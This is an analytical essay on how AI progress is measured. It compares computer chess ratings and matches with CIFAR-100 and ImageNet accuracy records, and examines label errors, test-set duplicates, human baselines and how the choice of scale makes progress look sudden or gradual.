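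Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had another reason to doubt Deep Blue's strength. While preparing for his own match against a computer, he went through the 1997 games with the program Fritz on his laptop and was shocked that Fritz seemed to play better than Deep Blue. This is weak evidence, because a program tends to rate its own moves above another machine's, but Kramnik found it convincing.

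Judging by the matches that followed, the best players and programs were close in strength for several years. Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. Programs then won clearly in 2005 and in 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, 4–2.

AI Impacts also arrives at 2006, by comparing ratings. That year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, which was still the human record when AI Impacts wrote. It is reassuring that the match results agree, because comparing ratings has a serious weakness. Ratings are only comparable among players who are connected through games. The Swedish association adjusted its scale in 2000 using games against people, but the programs earned their later gains mainly against other programs. A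 new program may gain points by being especially good at punishing mistakes that programs make and grandmasters don't.

Different lists also disagree about the same program. Eckersley and Nasser include a rating of 2995 for Rybka 1.1 in May 2006 from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), 93 points above the Swedish rating for the slightly later Rybka 1.2. An error of this size greatly affects the date when the leading program passed 2851. It had done so by the end of 2002 if the Swedish ratings were 100 points too low for a comparison with humans, but did so only in 2008 if they were 100 points too high.

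The date also depends on which human the programs are compared with. Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 was the highest anyone had reached, but he retired from competitive chess in 2005. Comparing programs with the players still active in 2006 would lower the threshold and give an earlier date. The crossover probably happened between 2002 and 2008, and the match results suggest the second half of that period.

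People's chances of beating the best chess programs faded over the years after 2006, and no particular game marks their end. Kramnik's loss that year ended the series of major matches between humans and machines, so later comparisons rely on ratings. At the end of 2008, the best program on the Swedish list was rated 387 points above Kasparov's peak, a gap at which the human would expect about 10 points from 100 games, mostly from draws. By 2023, when the list closed, the top program was rated 3586, and Carlsen at his best would expect fewer than two points from 100 games. The Elo formula never gives an expected score of exactly zero, so no rating marks the point at which people lost any chance of winning.

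All these estimates apply to games that last a few hours. Programs became dangerous opponents earlier in fast chess, where people have no time to plan deeply. In correspondence chess, with days for each move, people probably stayed ahead for longer, and the best players may have been able to beat computers for some years after 1997. The search tree grows so quickly that a program given ten times as long searches only a little deeper, while a strong player can use the extra time to follow a few important lines to great depth. No rating series shows when computers overtook people in correspondence chess, and players later began to use engines themselves, so their results no longer show what an unaided person can do.

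AI Impacts counts about 49 years from beginner level in 1957 to superhuman play in 2006. Both dates are uncertain, and the span could be as short as about 37 years, if programs reached a rating of 800 only in the mid-1960s and passed the best humans in 2002, or as long as 51, if Moravec's date of 1957 is right and they passed the best humans in 2008. Either way, machines took decades to cross the human range, and in 1997 they were close to the top of it.

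### Can chess be saturated?

A benchmark can saturate only if it has a ceiling, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess ability. But most experts believe a game between two perfect players would end in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent that never made a losing mistake.

Draws also limit how far apart two ratings can be. Suppose the stronger program never loses and draws a fraction d of its games. Its score is then 1 − d/2, and the Elo formula turns this into a rating lead:

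lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

If a chess program never loses to its opponent and draws 50% of their games, its Elo lead is 191 points. The lead falls to 35 points with 90% draws, and to between 3 and 4 with 99%. If strong programs almost always draw, their ratings bunch together at the top of the list, much as benchmark accuracies do just below 100%.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs, ends each season with a match called the superfinal, which now has 100 games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists every superfinal Stockfish has won. The table shows five of those wins.

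| Superfinal ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Winning margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | LCZero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 9 |
| April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 19 |
| October 2023 | LCZero | 27 | 50 | 23 | 4 |
| April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 18 |

Draws peaked at 81 in 2019 and have since fallen to 36, even though the programs have become stronger, probably because the organisers decide how the games begin. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) describes a match in which Jeroen Noomen chose the opening lines and the programs played each line twice, swapping colours after the first game. An organiser can make draws less common by choosing positions that clearly favour one side, and swapping colours keeps the match fair to both programs.

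Chessdom's figures do not isolate the effect of the openings, since the opponents and the hardware also changed. Pohl's tests, which start games from a large collection of unbalanced openings, show it more directly. In 39,000 games, White won 36.5% and Black won 41 games, about one in a thousand. Almost every decisive game went to White, the side with the better starting position. The remaining 63.4% of games were draws, so the strongest programs often fail to beat each other even from a better position.

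Fewer draws do not necessarily make it easier to tell two programs apart. If each program wins with White from the same opening, both games are decisive but the pair is tied. The 2023 superfinal could therefore have 50 decisive games and a margin of only four points. In 2022 Stockfish lost nine games, but according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points*, it did not lose the two-game pair from any opening.

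A match full of draws can also be quite informative, because draws leave less room for luck. The two 2019 superfinals in the table both had 81 draws. If every game is treated as independent, Stockfish's score was only 0.2 standard errors above 50% in the February match, effectively a tie, but 2.1 above in October. Stockfish won the 2026 match by twice as many points as in October, but with less than half as many draws, so the figure was only slightly higher, at 2.3. Comparing pairs of games would be better, particularly for the unbalanced openings of recent seasons, but it requires the result of each pair.

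Testers keep chess useful for ranking programs by choosing the openings, but the games then measure how well a program wins from a good position and survives in a bad one, often in positions that neither side would have chosen. Benchmark makers do something similar when they replace easy questions with harder ones. A rating lead depends on how often the programs draw, so the same two programs can be further apart on one list than on another because the testers used different openings.

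### The highest ratings now

The highest engine rating depends on the list. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 on TCEC's own list during Season 27, after scoring 61% against opponents with an average rating of 3625. Pohl gives Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, a rating of 3905, but he chose that number as the fixed point of his scale. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings have had no realistic human equivalent since programs became superhuman. In Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from any of these ratings would not reliably measure how far programs are ahead of people.

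Progress within a single list is easier to interpret. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19, or about 30 a year. According to Chessdom, Stockfish gets noticeably stronger every TCEC season, but its rivals are catching up. Three programs used to dominate the top division, but at least six had a realistic chance of reaching the Season 29 superfinal, and one of them, Reckless, reached it.

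Some of the top programs are already too close to rank. On its Fischer Random list from December 2025, CCRL rated Torch at 4090, Stockfish at 4081 and Reckless at 4077, with a margin of error of about 10 points for the first two. This meets one of the two conditions for saturation, but nobody can check the other because nobody knows how a perfect player would score against these programs. Researchers have worked out perfect play only for positions with few pieces left, which they store in databases called tablebases. About a third of the games in the Season 27 superfinal ended because they reached such a position.

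Small improvements now take a very large number of games to detect. Pohl tests each new development version of Stockfish in 3,000 games, which takes five days. In November 2026 he reported a gain of four points over the version from a week earlier, with a margin of error of nine points.

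## Image classification from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet

Image classification, unlike chess, has an answer key and a highest possible score. Researchers have also kept the same test images for years. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy rose from 57% in 2013 to 96% in 2020. But the later systems also learned from images outside the benchmark, and some answers in the key are wrong.

### The images

CIFAR-100 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 600 for each of 100 categories, such as apples, keyboards, skunks and maple trees. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. As *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units* (2013) explains, systems train on 500 images from each category and are tested on the other 100, for a total of 10,000 test images.

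The CIFAR-100 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered by automatically searching the web for some 75,000 concepts. Every picture was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

CIFAR-10 has the same source and number of images as CIFAR-100 but only ten categories, such as birds, ships and trucks. It therefore provides 5,000 training images per category instead of 500, and a random guess is right 10% of the time instead of 1%. Telling a bird from a truck is also easier than telling a maple from an oak. Barz and Denzler (2019) note in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that CIFAR-100 contains line drawings, cartoons and pictures of several objects of the same kind, which the makers of CIFAR-10 left out. In 2016, the best networks of one design misclassified 3.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 18.3% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

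### How the record rose

The table shows selected record scores on CIFAR-100. Each date is the month the paper first appeared, but researchers often revise their papers, so some scores may be a few months newer.

| Date | Method | Accuracy | Outside images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Stochastic pooling | 57.49% | none |
| February 2013 | Maxout | 61.43% | none |
| November 2015 | Exponential linear units | 75.72% | none |
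| March 2016 | Residual network, 1,001 layers | 77.29% | none |
| May 2016 | Wide residual network | 81.7% | none |
| August 2016 | DenseNet | 82.82% | none |
| May 2017 | Shake-Shake | 84.15% | none |
| February 2018 | ShakeDrop | 87.81% | none |
| May 2018 | AutoAugment | 89.3% | none |
| November 2018 | GPipe | 91.3% | ImageNet |
| December 2019 | BiT-L | 93.51% | JFT-300M |
| October 2020 | Sharpness-aware minimization | 96.08% | ImageNet and JFT |

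The main obstacle in 2013 was that image classifiers memorised their training images and did much worse on new ones. These classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image and then summarise, or pool, the responses in each small region. Max pooling, a common method, keeps only the strongest response. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a network with max pooling misclassified only 0.17% of the training images but 50.90% of the test images.

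Their remedy was to pick one response from each region at random, with a probability proportional to its strength:

pᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aₖ

Here aᵢ is the strength of response i, and the sum runs over the region. If a region has responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the network keeps the 3 three times out of four and the 1 otherwise. It therefore processes a slightly different version of the same picture each time, which makes the picture harder to memorise. Techniques that hinder memorisation like this are called regularisation. The training error rose to 21.22%, but the test error fell to 42.51%; the previous best was 45.17%.

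The shortage of examples also affected the next record. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) held back some training images to choose their settings and reached an error of 41.48%. Retraining on the full training set reduced it to 38.57%. They had done little tuning for CIFAR-100 because they lacked time. By the end of 2013, another team had reached 36.85% with a larger network that used the dataset's 20 groups of related categories, so that similar categories could share what the network had learned.

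Larger and deeper networks account for much of the progress in 2015 and 2016. A residual network has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction. This made it practical to train networks with hundreds of layers, but more layers did not always help. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists an error of 25.16% for an original residual network with 110 layers and 27.82% for one with 1,202 layers. An improved design with 1,001 layers reached 22.71%. The paper also introduced a network with only 40 layers, each four times as wide as usual. It had slightly fewer adjustable parameters and a lower error (21.18%) than the 1,001-layer network, and it trained eight times as fast. A still wider version set the record of 18.3%.

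Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images (usually mirrored or slightly shifted), was already standard by then. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports that augmentation cut the same network's error from 23.42% to 19.25%, a larger gain than many of the new designs of those years produced. The record in that paper, an error of 17.18%, came from a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block.

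From 2017 to mid-2018, the gains came mostly from stronger regularisation and augmentation. *Shake-Shake regularization* (Gastaldi, 2017) mixed the outputs of a network's parallel branches in random proportions during training and reached an error of 15.85%. *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning* (Yamada et al., 2018) extended the idea to other kinds of residual network and set a record of 12.19%.

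In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk and colleagues (2018) used an automatic search to choose how to alter training images. A program proposed about 15,000 combinations of operations such as rotating an image or changing its colours. For each combination, the researchers trained a small network and rewarded the program for how well that network did on held-back images. They ran the search on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 and also used the best combinations on CIFAR-100. The same large network had a CIFAR-100 error of 14.0% with basic augmentation, 12.2% when they also blanked out a square of each training image, and 10.7% with the combinations from the search.

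### Records that used outside data

All the later records in the table come from networks that were pretrained, meaning they were first trained on many other images. In *GPipe*, Huang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network with 557 million parameters on ImageNet, then continued its training on CIFAR-100, with the small images enlarged to 480 by 480 pixels. Pretraining brought the error down to 8.7%. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2019) pretrained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images.

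These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The original task was to learn 100 categories from 500 small pictures of each. This is much easier for a network that has already been trained on millions of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) presents a method that searches for parameter values whose error stays low when the values change slightly. It reports results with three amounts of outside data, which show how much difference that data makes.

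| Outside images | Lowest CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | 7.44% |
| ImageNet and JFT | 3.92% |

The networks also differ, so the data alone contributed less than the table suggests. But the new training method contributed little to the last figure, since the same pretrained network had an error of 4.07% without it.

Without outside data, the record error rate fell from 10.7% in May 2018 to 10.3% in October 2020. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, and the standard error of a single score at that level is about 31 images. In the same period, the record with outside data fell from 10.7% to 3.92%. A curve that joins all the records shows steady improvement to the end of 2020, although progress on the original task had almost stopped two years earlier.

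Scores do not seem to have moved much since 2020, but the evidence is weak. Codesota's *CIFAR-100*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, labels the benchmark saturated and reports no meaningful movement for more than two years. It lists only four results, and the best is 94.55%, well below the score from October 2020. It dates that result to December 2025, though the model, Google's ViT-H/14, is from a 2020 family. When the site has no publication date, it uses the date it collected the result.

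### Wrong labels and the ceiling

The accuracy ceiling on CIFAR-100 depends on how many of its test labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten well-known test sets for label errors. They had a network classify test images it had not trained on, and flagged those whose recorded labels conflicted most strongly with its predictions. On CIFAR-100, they flagged 2,235 of the 10,000 test images. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the recorded label, the network's alternative, both or neither. If fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label, Northcutt and colleagues counted it as an error.

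| Workers' verdict | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other label is right | 18 | 318 | 1,428 |
| Both labels are right | 0 | 20 | 597 |
| Neither label is right | 4 | 37 | 293 |
| No majority | 32 | 210 | 598 |
| All label errors | 54 | 585 | 2,916 |
| Share of test images | 0.54% | 5.85% | 5.83% |

(ImageNet's test answers are secret, so its column covers the 50,000 images of the validation set, which researchers commonly use instead.)

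These counts give a rough ceiling for CIFAR-100. Suppose the workers were right and a perfect classifier always names what is in the picture. It would disagree with the key on the 318 images that clearly belong to another category and on the 37 where neither label fits. On the remaining 230 disputed images it might agree or disagree. Its score would therefore lie between 9,415 and 9,645 out of 10,000:

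(10,000 − 585) / 10,000 = 94.15%

(10,000 − 318 − 37) / 10,000 = 96.45%

The record of 96.08% falls inside this range. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a range of 99.46% to 99.78%, which includes the 99.70% record from the same 2020 paper. By this estimate, both benchmarks reached their ceilings in 2020.

A system that scores at the ceiling may still make real mistakes. The system that scored 96.08% gave 392 answers that differ from the key, so it must have given the recorded label on at least 193 of the 585 disputed images. It could have reached the same score by repeating many of the key's mistakes and making real mistakes of its own. If it gave the recorded label on half of the 355 images where that label is clearly wrong, about 215 of its 392 misses would be on other images, and some or all of those could be plain errors.

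A network can repeat mistakes in test labels it has never seen, because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake. A human labeler is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. If the training set contains enough tigers labeled "cheetah", a network can learn which pictures of tigers are likely to have that label.

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 networks on only the ImageNet images for which workers checking the labels had agreed that a different label was correct. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable because a network's answer cannot match both labels. The result still shows that the large networks matched the faulty labels more often, though Northcutt and colleagues leave open why. Over the whole test set, correcting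 the labels hardly changed the order of the networks.

Small differences near the ceiling are therefore hard to interpret. The record of 96.08% and the 94.55% on Codesota's list differ by 153 images, or about five standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But there are far more disputed images, 585 in all, and the higher score may partly reflect a closer match with the labellers' habits.

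The ceiling itself is uncertain. Northcutt and colleagues checked only flagged images, so they call their counts a lower bound. For ImageNet they also had experts examine a sample of the other images, spending more than a minute on each instead of the workers' five seconds. The experts found problems in 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. In most of these additional cases both labels fitted (9.1% of the unflagged images), and the other label was the right one less often (3.2% of the unflagged images).

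The ImageNet record in the 2020 paper, a top-1 error of 11.39%, is lower than the 20% estimate. This is possible because a network can name the labeled object in a picture that shows several. A similar expert review of CIFAR-100 might lower its ceiling, meaning the best systems match even more faulty labels than calculated above. It could also raise the ceiling if the workers rejected correct labels because the pictures were so small.

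### Near-copies in the training set

A test image is also a poor measure of recognition if the system has trained on almost the same picture. Barz and Denzler used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. Most of the matches they counted were the same photograph with different cropping or colours, and the rest were exact copies or different photographs that look the same at first glance.

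In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had such a match in the training set, and another 104 had one within the test set. The paper's abstract gives the share of test images with duplicates in the training set as 10%, but that figure includes both groups, and the correct share is 8.9%. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images, or 2.9%, had a match in the training set.

The near-copies made the test easier. A 110-layer residual network misclassified 2.9% of the 891 images with a match and 26.1% of the full test set, which implies an error rate of about 28% on the images without one. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and retested six types of network. The average CIFAR-100 error rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the best network's error rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, but the ranking of the six did not change.

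The effect should be smaller for the best systems of 2020 because they make so few errors. If the 96.08% system classified all 891 near-copies correctly, its 392 errors were all among the other 9,109 images. Its error rate on those images would be 4.3%, compared with 3.9% on the full test set. Near-copies therefore raised the scores of the 2016 networks by a few points but can explain little of the latest scores.

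Pretraining could also have introduced copies, since a collection of 300 million web images may well include some of the test pictures. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed fewer than 50,000 duplicates of test images from JFT before training their largest model. They also measured the effect of leaving the duplicates in, and the results barely changed.

### A new test set for CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images. Researchers had used the original for about a decade, long enough to have tuned their methods to it unintentionally. Cubuk and colleagues report the following results, and the errors on the original test set can be calculated from the differences they give.

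| System | Error on the original test set | Error on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| ShakeDrop | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| Shake-Shake | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| ShakeDrop with AutoAugment | 1.5% | 4.4% |

All three systems did much worse on the new images but stayed in the same order. Near-duplicates explain only a small part of the drop. When Barz and Denzler replaced the near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, the average error rose by 0.41 points.

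The AutoAugment system's lead over the same network without it grew from 1.6 points on the old test set to 3.3 on the new images. A newer method should have lost some of its lead if years of tuning to the old test set were the main cause of the higher error on the new images, so it is more likely that those images are somewhat harder. Three systems are not many, but rankings on ImageNet held up in the same way. The improvements on CIFAR-10 were therefore real, although an error of 1.5% overstated how well the system would do on fresh pictures of the same kind.

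Cubuk and colleagues point out that their system's error rose by the fewest percentage points. But it also rose by the largest factor, 2.9 compared with about 2.4 or 2.5 for the other two systems, so which system held up best depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

### What CIFAR is still good for

The CIFAR benchmarks no longer rank the best systems, but they are still useful for experiments on training methods because networks can train quickly on their small images. In one experiment in the sharpness-aware minimization paper, the researchers gave 80% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels and left the test set unchanged. Ordinary training then reached 26.2% accuracy, while sharpness-aware minimization reached 77.9%. A few dozen wrong labels in the test set are too few to matter to a gap that large. Researchers also use CIFAR-10 for speed contests,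 in which the winner is whoever trains a network to a preset accuracy in the least time.

### ImageNet and the people it was compared with

ImageNet's curve is steeper and better known. The winning top-5 error in its annual competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. In 2015 a single residual network reached 4.49% on the validation set, and several networks combined won that year's competition with 3.57%. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and the later winners were all convolutional networks.

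*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares these results with human performance. It bases the beginner level on five people connected with AI Impacts who tried the task. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (a 19% error rate). They were not a random sample, and they had no time limit, so their scores depended partly on patience. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of the two ImageNet annotators. By these standards, machines passed the beginner level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015, taking three years to cross the human range.

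With so few people tested, the estimate depends a good deal on which of them are counted. Machines passed the weakest of the five amateurs by 2012 at the latest, but they didn't pass the strongest, who had an error of 11%, until 2013 or 2014. If the second trained annotator, with an error of 12.0%, had been the only one tested, machines would also have passed trained humans in 2013 or 2014, and the crossing would have taken one or two years. Measured against the 2.4% error that the two annotators reached together, even the 2015 winner would have fallen short.

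The human baseline for CIFAR-10 rests on even less evidence. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy spent a weekend classifying 400 images and got about 94% right, as he describes in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). The standard error for a sample that size is 1.2 percentage points, so a repeat could easily have given 92% or 96%. He thought some of the images he missed were unfair.

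The best system at the time was about 80% accurate. The training set seemed too small to contain examples of everything in the test, so Karpathy thought it would be hard to do better, though 85% to 90% might be possible. By February 2013 the record was above 90%, and in 2015 he added a note that the state of the art was now 95% and his prediction had been "way off". Machines had passed the only person in the comparison within about four years.

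No human score for CIFAR-100 seems to have become a standard reference the way Karpathy's 94% did for CIFAR-10. His score is no substitute, because anyone can keep ten categories in mind, while 100 take practice. Because some of CIFAR-100's labels are wrong, even a careful expert could not expect to score much above 96%.

AI Impacts puts the time machines took to cross the human range at three years for ImageNet and about 49 years for chess, but the two ranges are not comparable. The top of the chess range is the best player in the world, in a game with professional players and more than a century of organised competition, whereas the top of the ImageNet range is one researcher who had practised on 500 pictures. AI Impacts notes that sorting ImageNet pictures is not a popular activity, so nobody knows how well a talented person would do after years of training. If such a person had an error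 rate of 3%, machines would have needed more than three years to cross the range, even though they improved at the same rate.

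## Why the same progress can look sudden or slow

The histories of computer chess and image classification suggest a simple argument:

1. Machines became good at chess suddenly, because a computer beat the world champion in May 1997.
2. Machines became good at classifying images slowly, because the CIFAR-100 record crept up for years without making news.
3. Progress in AI is therefore sudden in some fields and gradual in others.

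A computer's victory at chess and a gradually rising record in image classification don't show how fast the systems were improving. A chess match ends in a win, a draw or a loss, while an accuracy score on 10,000 images can rise in thousands of small steps. Progress could therefore look sudden in chess and slow in image classification even if both fields improved at the same steady rate. Testing this explanation requires comparing them on a common measure, such as the time machines took to cross the range of human performance.

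### Crossing times

By AI Impacts' dates, machines took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and three years on ImageNet, the reverse of what the argument suggests. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives more than 30 years for Go. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds checkers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and divides the ImageNet years differently.

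| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Higher rating than any human, 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | Could challenge a respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | about 40 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| Limit hold'em | Better than an average player, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
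| ImageNet (*AI Performance on Human Tasks*) | About twice the human error rate, 2013 | Half the human error rate, 2017 | 4 |
| ImageNet (AI Impacts) | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained annotators, 2015 | 3 |

The evidence for some of these dates is weak. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings, so the 1987 date comes from informed guesses by the developer of a successful Go program and by a Go wiki. The 2017 date has better support. That May, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should beat him more than half the time. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to games against people. Comparisons of chess ratings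 have the same weakness.

The chess range is also wider because it ends at the best player in history, while the ImageNet range ends at one briefly trained annotator. A fairer comparison would use a narrower chess range, such as beginner to average player, which AI Impacts rates at 800 and 1500. At the average pace from 1957 to 2006, a program would need about 16 years to go from one to the other. Chess still looks slower than ImageNet, which took three years, but the gap is much smaller than it is with the full chess range, which took 49.

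How fast progress looks also depends on whether the comparison includes the time machines spent below the human range. AI Impacts found that chess programs apparently played at beginner level as soon as they could play a complete game, whereas image classifiers needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person. The low end of the human range is a much higher standard for images than for chess, because an "untrained" adult has been recognising objects since infancy, while a chess beginner has only just learned the rules.

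These dates do not show exactly how much faster one field moved than the other, but they are strong evidence that machines did not master chess quickly.

### How a steady rise in chess became an event

A rise from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 averages about 43 Elo points a year. Actual progress was less even, but a constant rate is useful for a thought experiment because it contains no jumps. Suppose a program improves at this rate and keeps playing the same champion, whose strength never changes. Its expected score is 10% when it is 382 points behind and 90% when it is 382 points ahead:

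400 × log₁₀(0.9 / 0.1) = 382 points

2 × 382 / 43 ≈ 18 years

Programs on the Swedish rating list gained 60 points a year between 1984 and 1997. At that rate, the same change would take about 13 years. Either way, the program would take more than a decade to go from occasional to near-certain success.

Far more people hear who won a match than follow a program's expected score. If half the games are drawn, the program has a 10% chance of winning a six-game match when its rating is about 92 points below its opponent's, and a 90% chance when its rating is about 144 points above. The program takes five and a half years to gain those roughly 236 points.

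| What people measure | Change | Time needed at 43 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score per game | 10% to 90% | 18 years |
| Chance of winning a six-game match | 10% to 90% | 5½ years |
| Result of a particular match | Not won to won | One day |

The program is the same in every row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general mechanism. A hidden score z rises smoothly, and a test reports only whether it has passed a threshold τ:

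A = 1 if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

A jumps from 0 to 1 when z passes τ, even though z itself never jumps. In chess, z is the program's strength and τ is the champion's. Luck also affects any single match, so the stronger player doesn't always win.

Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue were 15 months apart. At the average rate, a program gains about 54 Elo points in that time, which would raise its expected score against the same opponent from 50% to 58%. Deep Blue may have gained more, since IBM had upgraded it. But the headline result changed from a win for Kasparov to a win for Deep Blue.

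A milestone that seems sudden can also reflect unusually fast progress, as in Go. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As of September 2015, no program had publicly beaten a professional in an even game. The following March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1. Alexander accepts that earlier programs had improved fairly gradually, but he thinks AlphaGo was a big leap. That leap helps explain why programs passed professional level so quickly after approaching it gradually.

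### How a steady fall in errors became a crawl

On CIFAR-100, the record error rate fell from 42.5% in January 2013 to 3.9% in October 2020, halving every 2.3 years on average. ImageNet's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, halving every 1.7 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* records a model with an error rate of 3.3% in 2016, and including that result lengthens the halving time to 1.9 years.

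Performance on the two benchmarks therefore improved at broadly similar rates, though the errors are not quite comparable because CIFAR-100 systems had one guess per image and ImageNet systems had five.

Splitting the CIFAR-100 record into three periods shows how the choice of scale changes its shape.

| Period | Length in years | Gain in accuracy (points) | Error rate | Halvings of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
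| January 2013 to November 2015 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 42.5% to 24.3% | 0.8 |
| November 2015 to May 2018 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 24.3% to 10.7% | 1.2 |
| May 2018 to October 2020 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 10.7% to 3.9% | 1.4 |

Progress appears to slow down when plotted as accuracy but to speed up when counted in halvings of the error. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, and a flattening curve is weak evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

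However, part of the slowdown was real. Among models trained without the outside images that later record holders used, the error halved about every 2.7 years until May 2018 and then barely changed.

The Elo formula allows a rough comparison between image classification and chess. A lead of 120 points doubles a player's odds, the ratio of expected points won to expected points lost. For an image classifier, the equivalent is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

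| Record | Period | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against a fixed opponent | 1957–2006 | 2.8 years |
| CIFAR-100 | 2013–2020 | 1.9 years |
| ImageNet | 2010–2015 | 1.5 years |

At the faster pace of the Swedish list, the chess figure would be 2.0 years, so on this scale too, image classification progressed at least as fast as chess. The comparison is loose because a fixed opponent is not much like a varied set of images.

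A single result can also look larger or smaller depending on the scale used to measure it. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts estimates how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's 2012 result represented. The best error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011, and AI Impacts uses 16.4% for AlexNet, slightly above the winning entry's 15.3%. The improvement equalled three years of progress in the raw error rate, four in its logarithm and six in its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. However, it considers the shape of the previous trend entirely ambiguous because there were only two earlier years of results.

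No single scale is right for every purpose. If someone has to correct a system's mistakes by hand on 10,000 photographs, an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 60% saves 1,000 corrections and one from 90% to 95% saves 500. If the system has to get a long series of pictures right without help, the second improvement is far more useful. Halving the error rate also stops being meaningful near 100% accuracy, where many of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key.

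### Test scores have no natural unit

Test scores can distort progress even when they are far below the maximum, because the share of tasks solved depends on which tasks the test's makers chose. Suppose developers release one model a year, and each can solve tasks one level harder than the previous model could. Three tests each contain 100 tasks, spread differently over five levels of difficulty. The first has 20 tasks at every level. The second has 80 at level three and five at each of the other levels. The third has 60 at level one, 20 at level two, 10 at level three, and five each at levels four and five.

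| Year | Evenly spread tasks | Mostly medium tasks | Mostly easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same five models seem to improve steadily on the first test, improve sharply in year three on the second, and slow down on the third. All three tests rank the models correctly, but the choice of tasks makes the pace of progress look different on each.

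Real benchmarks are also hard to interpret because nobody has an independent measure of their difficulty, and people and machines find different things hard. When a model's score on 300 maths problems rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics generally, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 required. Finding out which requires looking at the problems, not just the score. For the same reason, a score of 50% does not mean a model is halfway to mastering mathematics.

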